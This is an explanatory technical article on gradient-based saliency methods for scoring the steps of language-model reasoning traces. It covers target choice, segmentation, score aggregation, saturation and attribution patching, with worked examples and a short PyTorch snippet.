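# Gradient-based saliency for the reasoning tokens of language models

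## Reasoning traces and what a saliency score is

Gradient-based saliency is a family of methods for estimating how strongly each part of a neural network's input influences a chosen output. The methods began with image classifiers, where they highlight the pixels that most influence the predicted label. Researchers now also apply them to reasoning models, which are language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The text between the question and the final answer is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A saliency score for part of a trace is a gradient-based estimate of how much that token or step influences a chosen model output, called the target. The target is most often the log-probability of the final answer. A step is a sentence, paragraph or longer segment that receives a single score.

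### From tokens to probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given a sequence $t_1, \dots, t_n$, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, $P(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_n)$. To generate text, it picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and repeats the computation.

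Most current models do this with an architecture called the transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail. The model first looks up an embedding for each token, a vector $x_i$ from a row of a learned table. A stack of layers then updates the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running vector as a residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it. In each layer, attention moves information between positions. At position $i$, it forms weighted sums over only the vectors at positions up to and including $i$, and adds the result to the stream at $i$. A feedforward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector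 at the final position into one raw score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

Because every layer has its own attention, an early token can affect a late prediction through many paths. A digit in the question may affect the answer directly, or it may change the vectors at hundreds of positions in the trace, which the answer's position then attends to.

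Running the model from embeddings to probabilities is a forward pass. A backward pass goes the other way: it starts from one chosen number at the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer, which yields the derivative of that number with respect to every quantity that fed into it. Training uses the derivatives with respect to the model's weights, because training changes the weights. Saliency methods leave the weights alone. They take the derivative of the target $F$ with respect to a token's vector:

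$$g_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

This gradient has as many entries as the vector itself, from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, and one backward pass supplies it for every position. It belongs to a particular occurrence of a token. The two 4s in "4 + 4" share an embedding, but their gradients generally differ. For a small change $\delta$ to the vector, the gradient predicts the new value of the target:

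$$F(x_i + \delta) \approx F(x_i) + g_i \cdot \delta$$

Two common methods reduce $g_i$ to one number. The gradient norm, which is the length of $g_i$, measures how fast the target can change as $x_i$ moves. Gradient times input, which is the inner product $g_i \cdot x_i$, estimates how much the target would fall if $x_i$ were set to zero.

### Why anyone would score a trace

A reasoning model writes its trace, then a marker that closes it, then the answer. Each token of the trace joins the question in the context, so the answer can depend on the whole trace. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) collected 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten hard mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

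Reading the trace is not a reliable way to find the steps that affect the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem. The model wrote twice that it had perhaps made a mistake, once in the problem setup and once in the coordinates of a point. The two steps look alike, but the first left the model's probability of reaching its eventual answer unchanged, while the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52% to about 94%. *State over Tokens* (2025), a conceptual paper, offers a reason to expect such cases. It distinguishes reasoning tokens from reasoning text, meaning the same tokens as an English reader understands them, and argues that the tokens carry the state of a computation from one pass of the model to the next. This role need not match the ordinary meaning of the words.

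Saliency scores can be used for debugging. Bogdan's group studied a trace in which a model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first headed towards 20, counting four bits for each of the five digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. In its thirteenth sentence, the model switched to converting the number to decimal, and its chance of reaching the right answer rose sharply from there. A developer investigating why a model fails on such problems would want a method that identifies that sentence. People who monitor traces for unsafe behaviour have a similar need, since a worrying sentence matters more if the model's output depends on it.

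Other uses include shortening traces and selecting what a model learns from. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that the answer often settles in a single step well before the trace ends, and that stopping there shortens traces by up to 55% with a negligible loss of performance. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (Wang, Liu and Ren, 2026) found that 30 to 40% of the segments in a trace held 80% of the total score, and used the scores to choose which segments a model should learn from.

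### Three questions behind one word

When people ask which part of a trace "mattered", they may mean any of three things. It helps to give each a name.

*Sensitivity* is how much the target would change if a token's vector moved slightly. The gradient gives this directly. Such a move is a little artificial, because the vocabulary is a finite set of vectors and a slightly moved vector generally corresponds to no token.

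The *removal* question is how much the target would change if the token or step were absent and everything else in the trace stayed as written. A fixed trace is one whose tokens stay as written while the model runs over them again, and taking something out of it is an ablation. In the simplest version, one computes the target with and without the token and subtracts. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a source as influencing a passage if removing the source would substantially affect the model's generation of that passage. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) also uses one given trace, and measures effects on the log-probability of its later parts.

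*Resampling* tests how the answer would change if the model wrote the rest of the trace again from a chosen or altered point, with the later steps free to differ. Because the model samples tokens at random, one has to repeat the run many times and compare the resulting answers. Bogdan and colleagues used 100 continuations for each condition, and Du and colleagues used 50 for each step.

A short trace shows how far the three can come apart. Suppose the question is "What is 17 × 24?" and a small model writes:

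1. 17 × 20 = 340.
2. 17 × 4 = 68.
3. 340 + 68 = 408.

The model then outputs the answer 408. The target is the log-probability of that answer, which we treat as a single token. The behaviour below is what one would expect of a small model, and the probabilities are invented.

The answer's sensitivity to step 2 is close to zero. By the time the model answers, it can copy 408 from step 3, and its probability for 408 is perhaps 0.999. The derivative of a log-probability with respect to the token's own logit is one minus the probability, here 0.001, so very little gradient passes back to any vector in the trace. Removing step 2 also has almost no effect, because step 3 still contains the finished sum. Under resampling, however, step 2 decides the answer. If we change 68 to 58, discard step 3 and let the model continue, it will probably add 340 and 58 and answer 398.

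For step 3, sensitivity is again small in absolute terms, even if the step has the largest gradient in the trace. But removal now does some damage, because the model has to add 340 and 68 without writing down the sum. If its probability for 408 drops from 0.999 to 0.7, the log-probability falls by about 0.36. With resampling from just before step 3, however, the model will nearly always write the same sum again and answer 408. The result of resampling also depends on what replaces the missing text. If step 2 had been cut in the same way, without inserting a wrong number, the model would most likely have recalculated 17 × 4.

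Resampling gives a different result from the other two because it lets the later tokens change. When the model wrote the trace, the 68 in step 2 helped determine which tokens followed. A backward pass over the fixed trace omits that effect because it treats the later tokens as given. The gradient score still includes indirect routes through the vectors at later positions, as well as direct attention from the answer to the step, but it omits every route that depends on choosing a different token. Ablation on a fixed trace omits the same routes. Wang and colleagues object to masking single segments for this reason, because the answer often barely changes while the later text remains intact.

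Sensitivity and removal are more closely related, since gradient times input is a first-order estimate of the effect of one kind of removal, replacing a token's vector with zero. The estimate is more accurate when the target is closer to linear between the real vector and zero. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports an early case in which gradients failed to show the effect of removal. A simple recurrent network trained to classify sentiment labelled the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, although the gradients put the weight almost entirely on the second clause. Given the second clause alone, the network confidently labelled it positive, so removing words with hardly any saliency had reversed the classification.

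Removal and resampling also seem to give different results on real reasoning traces. Bogdan and colleagues masked all attention to one sentence at a time in a fixed trace, measured the effect on each later sentence, and compared these effects with estimates from resampling. The two were positively correlated in 19 of 20 traces, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The correlation is low partly because of sampling noise and partly because masking is meant to measure only the direct effect of one sentence on another, while resampling also includes indirect effects.

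Which of the three notions of importance is correct depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to delete superfluous steps from a finished trace needs to know the effect of removing them. Someone who wants to know whether a plan in the tenth sentence steered the model towards its answer needs resampling, although a step can be logically indispensable and still score zero. Du and colleagues describe a strong model evaluating a logical expression, which will reach the right answer from any point in the trace, so no single step raises its chances. In practice researchers often compute sensitivity, because it takes little compute, and hope that it approximates one of the others. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) makes this substitution explicitly. It ranks steps by gradient norms, but calls a step important only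 if the model can no longer reach the correct answer without it.

### From pixels to reasoning traces

The modern form of the method dates to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), in which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman computed the derivative of an image classifier's score for a class with respect to every pixel, in one backward pass. They took a large derivative to mean that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (2014) applied the idea to text, scoring words and also whole sentences, the latter by stopping the backward pass at the level where the network represents sentences. In 2015, Li and colleagues scored word embeddings and noticed that as a network generated a sentence, the original input had less influence and the network's own earlier words had more. In 2017,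 Sundararajan and colleagues published integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from an uninformative input to the real one, partly because the gradient at the real input can be close to zero.

*Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) seems to be the first paper to apply gradient-based saliency to chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples in the prompt lead a model to explain itself before answering. Its models had up to six billion parameters. Work on long traces followed in 2025, when Cohen-Wang and colleagues named the task of tracing an answer back to the reasoning before it "thought attribution" and tested gradient norms on a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model. A method that learned from ablations did better. In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*,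 Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) computed scores from both attention and gradients, then pooled them to map how steps in a long trace influence one another. *DeltaTrace* (October 2026) keeps the backward pass through the network but replaces derivatives with the slopes of finite changes, so that the scores divide up the drop in log-probability caused by masking the tokens.

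## Choosing the output, the units and what stays fixed

A backward pass starts from one number, so anyone computing a saliency map must choose which number to explain. They must also choose how to group the tokens and what to hold constant. Each choice can change how the steps of the same trace rank by saliency.

### The target

The usual target, the log-probability of the answer, is a sum when the answer has several tokens:

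$$F = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the model's full response, including its reasoning, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of positions to explain. *DeltaTrace* uses this formula both with $\mathcal{T}$ as the answer alone and with $\mathcal{T}$ as the whole response. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a judge model gives a verdict on a response, and $\mathcal{T}$ contains only the position of the verdict token, so the target is that token's log-probability.

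Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, differentiate the answer loss instead of the log-probability. The standard loss is the negative log-probability, often averaged over the answer's tokens. Using it reverses the sign of every gradient and, if the loss is averaged, rescales them all by the same factor. Gradient norms therefore keep their ranking, but gradient times input changes sign, so a token that supports the answer appears to oppose it.

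A logit behaves differently. If $z_v$ is the logit of vocabulary token $v$ and $p_v$ its probability, the gradient of the log-probability of answer token $a$ is

$$\nabla \log p_a = \sum_v p_v \,(\nabla z_a - \nabla z_v)$$

The gradient of $\log p_a$ compares the answer $a$ with its competitors, but it shrinks towards zero as $p_a$ approaches 1. The gradient of the logit $z_a$ alone does not, which helps when the model is confident. However, it gives a score to an input that raises all logits equally, even though that input leaves the probabilities unchanged. The gradient of the difference $z_a - z_b$ avoids both problems, provided there is a sensible rival answer $b$.

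The target can also be a later step of the trace. Nikankin and colleagues sum the probabilities of all tokens in a later step and differentiate the sum with respect to the embeddings of each earlier step, which takes one backward pass per target step. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, a token with probability 0.01 has a hundredth of the weight in this sum that it would have in a sum of log-probabilities. Wei and colleagues, who measure ablation effects on later steps, average the log-probability over the tokens of the target step so that long and short targets are comparable.

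Some evidence suggests that the choice of output affects which tokens rank highest. In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) masked tokens and found that the average logits over the answer identified more of the decisive tokens than the answer's log-likelihood did.

### The correct answer and the answer given

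When a trace ends in a wrong answer, the target can be either that answer or the correct one. Suppose a trace for the earlier problem, about the number of binary digits in the base-16 number 66666, reaches the wrong answer, 20, by counting four bits for each of the five digits. The counting step should receive a positive signed score if the target is the log-probability of 20, and a negative one if the target is the log-probability of the correct answer, 19. Targeting the wrong answer helps a developer find out why the model gave it, while targeting the correct answer shows which steps moved the model towards or away from it. Wang and colleagues use the correct answer because they want to find text worth training on.

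Gradient norms may fail to separate the two cases. Treat 19 and 20 as single tokens that share nearly all the probability. The formula above then reduces to

$$\nabla \log p_{20} \approx p_{19}\,(\nabla z_{20} - \nabla z_{19}), \qquad \nabla \log p_{19} \approx -\,p_{20}\,(\nabla z_{20} - \nabla z_{19})$$

The two gradients point in opposite directions, and their lengths differ by the same factor at every step, so their norms rank the steps identically. Only a signed score shows which answer a step favours. For multiple-choice questions, *ABLE* (2026) explains every option by computing gradient times input separately for each option's log-probability, which gives every question token one score per option.

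### Locating the answer

All of these targets require the positions of the answer's tokens. If the model writes its answer between tags or in a LaTeX box, a pattern match will find it. Otherwise, researchers can append a phrase that elicits the answer. Nikankin's group adds `So the answer is \boxed{` for DeepSeek and OLMo models. For GPT-OSS-20B, they first insert the markers that end the reasoning and open the final message, as the model normally does before answering. The open brace makes the next token the start of the answer, so the target is well defined even if the trace stops halfway. The appended phrase also receives scores, which are best left out of the ranking.

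Forcing an answer early can hide the influence of planning. If a necessary calculation always comes late in the trace, the answers forced before it will be wrong, and the plan that led to it will get no credit. Bogdan and colleagues forced an answer 100 times after each sentence and measured how far each sentence shifted the distribution of answers. In their traces, calculations caused the largest shifts under forced answers, whereas planning and backtracking sentences had the largest effects under resampling.

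The same answer can also be written in several forms. Nikankin and colleagues give the example of $-10 \le x \le 1$ and $x \in [-10, 1]$, and note that such cases limit the direct use of token probabilities. A step that makes the model more likely to write the interval will lower the log-probability of the inequality without changing the mathematical answer. Problems with integer answers largely avoid this. For other problems, one can add the probabilities of the known forms before taking the logarithm.

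### Tokens, sentences and longer segments

Gradients give every token a score, but maps of these scores are hard to read. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) studied how a suggestion in the prompt influences a model's response, and used integrated gradients to score edits to the residual stream just after the middle layer. In one of the two models, the token that appeared most often among the top 5% of scores was an indent of four spaces, and 29.5% of its occurrences were in that group. Activation patching indicated that the question and such filler tokens carried a substantial part of the suggestion's influence, so it would have been a mistake to discard these scores as noise. A vector in the middle of the network can hold information from earlier text even at a blank space, but the input embedding of an indent holds none,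 so scores at the embeddings need not show the same pattern. Wherever the scores are taken, a segmentation rule should assign whitespace and punctuation to some step instead of dropping them.

Bogdan's group prefers sentences as units because they are more coherent than tokens, often match the reasoning steps a language model picks out when asked, and are less likely than paragraphs to mix several steps. Nikankin and colleagues split the text at two consecutive newlines, or at a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark followed by a space or newline. This rule leaves "3.5" intact, but it would cut a numbered item such as "1. Compute the sum" after the numeral.

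Wang and colleagues cut traces into longer segments at words that signal a change of direction, such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "However", when these open a new paragraph. They left out "Hmm" and most uses of "But", which smaller models often write as filler. Restoring their original, broader keyword list raised the average number of segments per trace from 22.5 to 33.5. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the segments selected under each list. With the finer segments, its accuracy rose from 46.9% to 51.5% when it always chose the most probable token, but was almost unchanged when it sampled, at 51.5% against 51.7%. The scoring method was the same throughout, so the gain came from the segmentation, but it is hard to give it much weight because it did not appear with sampling.

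### Combining token scores

After segmentation, one needs a rule that turns many token scores into one. Here is a row of invented scores, such as gradient times input might give, for a step A of four tokens followed by a step B of nine:

`+0.4 +0.1 +0.3 +0.2 | +0.4 −0.3 +0.1 −0.2 +0.3 −0.1 +0.1 −0.2 +0.1`

| Rule | Formula | Step A | Step B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | $\sum s_i$ | 1.0 | 0.2 | A |
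| Sum of absolute values | $\sum \lvert s_i \rvert$ | 1.0 | 1.8 | B |
| Mean absolute value | $\frac{1}{N}\sum \lvert s_i \rvert$ | 0.25 | 0.20 | A |
| Length-normalised sum | $\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum \lvert s_i \rvert$ | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |

The signed sum has the clearest meaning. For gradient times input, it is the first-order estimate of how far the target would fall if all vectors in the step were set to zero together. In *DeltaTrace*, the signed sum over a sentence is that sentence's share of the measured change in log-probability. But positive and negative scores cancel, so a step with both strong support and strong opposition can sum to near zero, as step B does.

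Wang and colleagues use absolute values because, they note, the opening segments of a trace often have negative sums even though they set up the problem, and a failed attempt may be a necessary part of the search. In their training experiments, choosing tokens by absolute score gave slightly better accuracy than choosing by signed score (46.1% against 45.2%). However, a large absolute sum doesn't show whether the step helped. In one of its tests, *DeltaTrace* ranks sentences by the sum of their positive scores only.

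Absolute scores can't cancel each other out, so a plain sum favours long steps, while a mean favours short ones that contain a single strong token. As a compromise, Wang and colleagues divide the sum by the square root of the length. This still gives long segments some advantage. If two segments have the same average absolute score and one is four times as long, the longer one scores twice as high. They found that the plain sum performed about equally well. The gradient norm of a whole step, which Nikankin and colleagues use, has the same square-root dependence on length because it is the square root of the sum of the squared token norms.

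### What a fixed trace leaves out

Holding the trace fixed avoids the difficulty of comparing sampled responses, which differ in wording and structure even for the same prompt. Im's group therefore ran the same response under two prompts, one of which suggested that the author of a story was in the wrong, and compared the next-token distributions at each position. The suggestion reduced one model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, yet a search of 500 responses found only 113 that acknowledged it. With the response fixed, any difference between the distributions comes from the suggestion, whether or not the text mentions it. Wei and colleagues also point out that a fixed trace is the right choice for explaining the particular steps a user sees.

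The disadvantage shows up in a short trace:

> x = 3, so y = x + 4 = 7, so the answer is 2y = 14

When the target is the log-probability of 14, the gradient includes both the direct effect of the 3 on the 14 and its indirect effect through the internal vector at the 7.

If we change the 3 to a 5 and keep the rest, the model still has y = 7 in the text and only has to double it, so it will probably still answer 14. Because the text now contradicts itself, the probability of 14 might fall from 0.99 to 0.97, a drop of about 0.02 in log-probability. If the 5 had been there before the model wrote the rest, the model would most likely have continued with y = 9 and answered 18. If the probability of 14 is then 0.01, the drop is about 4.6, over 200 times as large. These figures are invented, but the gap is typical of any calculation with written intermediate results.

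The product rule shows exactly what is missing. Let $c$ be the vector of the early token, $r$ a possible continuation of the trace and $a$ the answer. The overall probability of the answer is an average over continuations:

$$P(a \mid c) = \sum_r P(r \mid c)\, P(a \mid c, r)$$

Its derivative has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial P(a \mid c)}{\partial c} = \sum_r P(r \mid c)\, \frac{\partial P(a \mid c, r)}{\partial c} + \sum_r P(a \mid c, r)\, \frac{\partial P(r \mid c)}{\partial c}$$

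A fixed trace gives only one term of the first sum, the term for the continuation the model wrote. It omits the second sum, which describes how the early token changes what the model writes next. In the example, the second sum accounts for nearly all of the effect.

Choosing a later step as the target recovers some of it. If the target is the log-probability of the 7, replacing the 3 with a 5 has a large effect, since "x + 4 = 7" is now wrong. One can then link the 3 to the 7 and the 7 to the 14. The gradient may still understate the first link, because the model already gave the 7 a probability close to 1. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, argue that methods which relate an output directly to the prompt discard this influence between generated tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes a similar problem in models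 that reason about images, where attributing the final prediction gives high scores to intermediate reasoning and low scores to the visual evidence behind it.

Another option is to explain the whole response, as *DeltaTrace* can, so that a word in the question gets credit for making the reasoning more probable. But the sum over response tokens then has thousands of terms for the reasoning and only a few for the answer, so the saliency map may mostly explain how the model phrased its reasoning.

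### Steps that state the answer

Traces often contain a sentence such as "So the answer is 14" before the final answer. The model can copy the number from there, so that sentence tends to receive the largest share of the score. This may accurately describe the last forward pass, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at 14.

One remedy is to remove such steps. Nikankin and colleagues delete a step if it contains the correct answer in a box, if it matches a pattern such as "Therefore, the answer is" followed by a value, or if it is enough on its own to produce the correct answer in at least four of five attempts. They then check that the remaining trace still leads to the answer and discard it if not. The check is necessary because the same step can both state the answer and calculate it. In the example above, "the answer is 2y = 14" also contains the last multiplication. The scores must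 also be recomputed on the shortened trace, which the model never wrote in that form.

The other remedy is to cut the trace where the answer is first determined and add a phrase that prompts the model to answer. Bogdan and colleagues stop their analysis once more than 98% of resampled continuations give the same answer. Nikankin and colleagues instead delete the steps that state the answer, then keep the shortest opening stretch of the trace that still reliably leads to the correct answer and to which the model assigns a reasonably high probability. This cut removes later verification, which would otherwise count as trivially removable.

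Researchers disagree about whether a cut discards anything valuable. Wang and colleagues found that 40% of the segments they rated as important came after the first segment to derive the correct answer, and they take this as evidence that later checking matters. But their ratings come from gradients, so some of these segments may score highly because they repeat the answer. Their filter against superficial elaboration should remove part of this effect. Their training results are modest evidence that the later segments are useful, since a model trained on their selection reached 46.9%, compared with 46.2% for one trained on everything up to and including the first correct solution.

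The model may also compute the answer before it writes the first derivation. *MicroLens* (2026) presents a tool that shows which words a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. In a four-billion-parameter model, the answer was often readable before the reasoning began. In such cases, no cut in the text isolates the steps that produced the answer. Nikankin and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping only questions that the model gets wrong in at least four of five attempts when answering without reasoning.

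## Scoring tokens with one backward pass

Once the target, the units and the fixed trace are settled, the scores that take the least compute need only one backward pass. Gradient norm and gradient times input both come from the approximation $F(x_i + \delta) \approx F(x_i) + g_i \cdot \delta$, but they assume different changes $\delta$.

### Two scores from one approximation

The gradient norm assumes the most damaging (or most helpful) change of a given size. Among all changes of length at most $\varepsilon$, the inner product $g_i \cdot \delta$ is largest when $\delta$ points along the gradient:

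$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} g_i \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \lVert g_i \rVert_2$$

Some methods instead use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $g_i$. Multiplied by $\varepsilon$, this norm gives the largest first-order change when each entry of the vector can move by up to $\varepsilon$.

Gradient times input assumes one particular change, $\delta = -x_i$, which takes the vector to zero:

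$$F(x_i) - F(0) \approx g_i \cdot x_i$$

The two scores can disagree about a pair of tokens. Suppose both tokens have the vector $(2, 0)$. The first has gradient $(0, 3)$, with norm 3, but its gradient times input is 0 because the target responds only to a direction in which the vector has no component. The second has gradient $(-1, 0)$, with norm only 1, but its gradient times input is −2, so zeroing the vector should raise the target by 2.

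The gradient norm depends on the scale of the vectors, so norms from different layers are hard to compare. Gradient times input avoids this problem because it is in the units of the target. However, it estimates the effect of setting a token's vector to zero, and the zero vector is not the embedding of any ordinary token, so the model may behave oddly there. Both scores also ignore curvature. The next term of the expansion is $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. This term grows with the square of the change, so it can be large when a whole token is removed.

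### The procedure and its cost

1. Join the question, the trace and the answer, and run the model over the whole sequence once with its weights frozen.
2. Compute the target, for example by adding up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.
3. Run one backward pass from that number.
4. Read the gradient at every trace position, either at the embeddings or at a chosen layer.
5. Reduce each gradient to a norm or an inner product, and combine the results within each step.

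For gradients at the embeddings, this takes a few lines of PyTorch with a typical open model:

```python
model.requires_grad_(False)
x = model.get_input_embeddings()(ids).detach().requires_grad_()
logp = model(inputs_embeds=x).logits[0].float().log_softmax(-1)
F = sum(logp[t - 1, ids[0, t]] for t in answer_positions)
F.backward()
g = x.grad[0]
grad_norm = g.norm(dim=-1)
grad_times_input = (g * x.detach()[0]).sum(-1)
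```

The index is `t - 1` because the model predicts each token at the position before it. An index that is off by one produces a plausible-looking map for the wrong target.

For intermediate layers, one stores each block's output during the forward pass and sets the software to retain its gradient. The same backward pass then gives gradients for every layer.

Gradient times input fails in the last layers. Most current models rescale each vector to a standard length before a block processes it. At the input to the last block, a trace token's vector can affect the answer only through this rescaling, so its length doesn't matter. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the vector, and gradient times input is zero up to rounding, even for a token whose removal would change the answer. After the last block, the gradient itself is zero at earlier positions, because no later attention layer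 can carry information from them to the answer.

A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, according to Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, so the whole procedure takes about as much computation as three forward passes. Deleting tokens one at a time takes one forward pass per token. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues collected averaged 4,208 tokens, and for a trace of that length, deletion takes about 1,400 times as much computation as the gradient. The real factor is somewhat smaller because each deletion run can reuse the states computed before the deleted token. Those traces averaged 144 sentences, so deleting whole sentences instead takes only about 50 times as much computation as the gradient, which is quite feasible for a few traces.

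Memory can be a tighter limit than time, because the backward pass needs intermediate results from every layer and position. *Adaptive GoGI-Skip* (Zhuang, 2025) scored 7,472 traces with a four-billion-parameter model in 12 hours on one consumer graphics card, or about six seconds per trace. But the dataset excluded traces longer than 1,500 tokens, and reasoning models often produce traces several times that length.

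### Saturation

A first-order estimate can be badly wrong where the target has flattened out. For example, $F(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ has derivative $5e^{-5} \approx 0.034$ at $x = 1$, so gradient times input is also about 0.034. Setting $x$ to 0, however, lowers $F$ from about 0.993 to 0, a drop about 29 times the estimate.

The same thing happens when the model is confident in its answer. If the answer $a$ has only one serious rival, $b$, the slope of $\log p_a$ with respect to the logit difference $m = z_a - z_b$ is $1 - p_a$. Suppose $m = 8$ and one step of the trace contributes all of it. The probability of $a$ is then 0.9997, and the first-order estimate of the step's effect is $8 \times 0.00034 \approx 0.003$. Without the step, the two answers would be equally likely and the log-probability would fall by 0.69, roughly 260 times the estimate. Reasoning models are often this confident by the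 time they answer.

The factor $1 - p_a$ multiplies the gradient at every position, so with a single-token answer and one serious competing token, it doesn't change the order of the steps within a trace. It does distort comparisons between traces. Other things being equal, scores are a hundred times larger in a trace where the answer has probability 0.9 than in one where it has 0.999. When an answer has several tokens, the least certain one dominates the sum. If the model gives the number a high probability but splits its probability between ways of formatting it, the map will mostly show what influenced the formatting.

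Using the logit difference $m$ as the target removes the factor. Heimersheim and Nanda, in *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching* (2024), favour it for measuring patching effects because most of them add up linearly in logits. If the target is still the log-probability, computing it in one operation, as in the code above, avoids a rounding problem. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, taking the softmax first rounds a probability of 0.999 up to 1, and the gradient becomes exactly zero.

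Saturation inside the network is more serious because it affects only some tokens. When a position gives almost all its attention to one token, a small change to that token's vector barely alters the attention weight, but a large change would alter it much more. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that gradient-based estimates miss important parts of a model for this reason. They recompute the attention weights exactly for each change and use the gradient only for the rest of the network, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

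They also found that cancellation can cause misses. A component may raise the target directly and lower it by a similar amount through later layers. A small error in either part can then make the estimated total far too small. They address this by repeating the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averaging the absolute estimates. Integrated gradients are a more general remedy for saturation.

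### Divergences from the model's own output

Some methods ask how far the whole distribution over answers moves, without singling out one answer. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original distribution $P_0$ and the distribution $P$ after a change:

$$D = \sum_v P_0(v) \log \frac{P_0(v)}{P(v)}$$

The KL divergence $D$ cannot be used directly as the target because its gradient at the unchanged input is zero for every token. The two distributions are equal there, so $D = 0$, which is a minimum because $D$ is never negative. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) avoids KL divergence for this reason.

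A way round the problem is to move off the minimum by adding random noise $\varepsilon$ to the embeddings, as Li and colleagues do when they use gradient times input to assign credit during training. Close to the minimum, $D \approx \frac{1}{2}\varepsilon^\top H \varepsilon$, where $H$ is now the Hessian of the divergence with respect to all the embeddings together. If $P_0$ stays fixed, the gradient is about $H\varepsilon$, and the score of token $i$ becomes

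$$s_i = \left| x_i \cdot (H\varepsilon)_i \right|$$

This differs from ordinary gradient times input. For normally distributed noise, the expression inside the bars is normally distributed around zero, so its sign is random and does not indicate whether a token supports the answer. The average size of $s_i$ is proportional to the noise level and reflects how the divergence curves when token $i$ moves along its own vector while all the tokens are moving. A single draw is a rough estimate, with a standard deviation of about 76% of its mean, so averaging several draws makes sense.

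The noise doesn't fix saturation either. With two possible answers, $H$ contains the factor $p_a(1 - p_a)$, which is about 0.001 when the model assigns 99.9% probability to one of them.

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), which trains classifiers to resist small changes to their inputs, deals with the same zero gradient. It also starts from a random direction, but then multiplies that direction by $H$ to turn it towards the one in which the output changes fastest. Repeating the multiplication would bring it closer, but one round was enough for good results in training.

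### The same estimate for internal states

Zero is only one possible replacement for a vector. With any other vector $x_i'$, the estimate becomes

$$F(x_i') - F(x_i) \approx g_i \cdot (x_i' - x_i)$$

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another and measures the effect. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, estimates that effect with the formula above. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every internal state at once. *From What to How* (2025), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, replaces activations with zero and notes that the result resembles gradient times input, applied to internal activations.

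For a reasoning trace, $x_i'$ could come from a run in which 68 is changed to 58. The score then estimates the effect of a specific error, which is easier to interpret than the effect of a zero vector. The two versions of the trace need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

Researchers have tested the linear estimate against activation patching, which gives the exact effect. Nanda found the estimate decent for small states, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for large ones, such as a whole residual stream. Token saliency usually works with the whole vector at a position, which is a large state. Syed and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects in a small model that completes Python documentation, and found a weak match ($R^2 = 0.27$), with estimates typically about twice the exact effects. Even so, ranking connections by these estimates recovered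 the known circuits, meaning the parts of a network responsible for a task, better overall than an established search method based on exact patching.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested fourteen combinations of model and task, with models of up to nine billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. Most of this error came from the curvature of the network after the patched component, so correcting for the component's own curvature increased the error. Their correction adds the term $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, which takes one more backward pass. On a task where Llama-3.1-8B must choose the right name to finish a sentence, this reduced the error from 19.8% to 8.4%, and splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced it to 3.5%.

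A single correction can also overshoot. In one small model, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps brought the error down to 18%. The number of steps also matters for the function $1 - e^{-5x}$, where the true effect is 0.993. One second-order correction raises the estimate only from 0.034 to 0.118, while five steps give 0.87.

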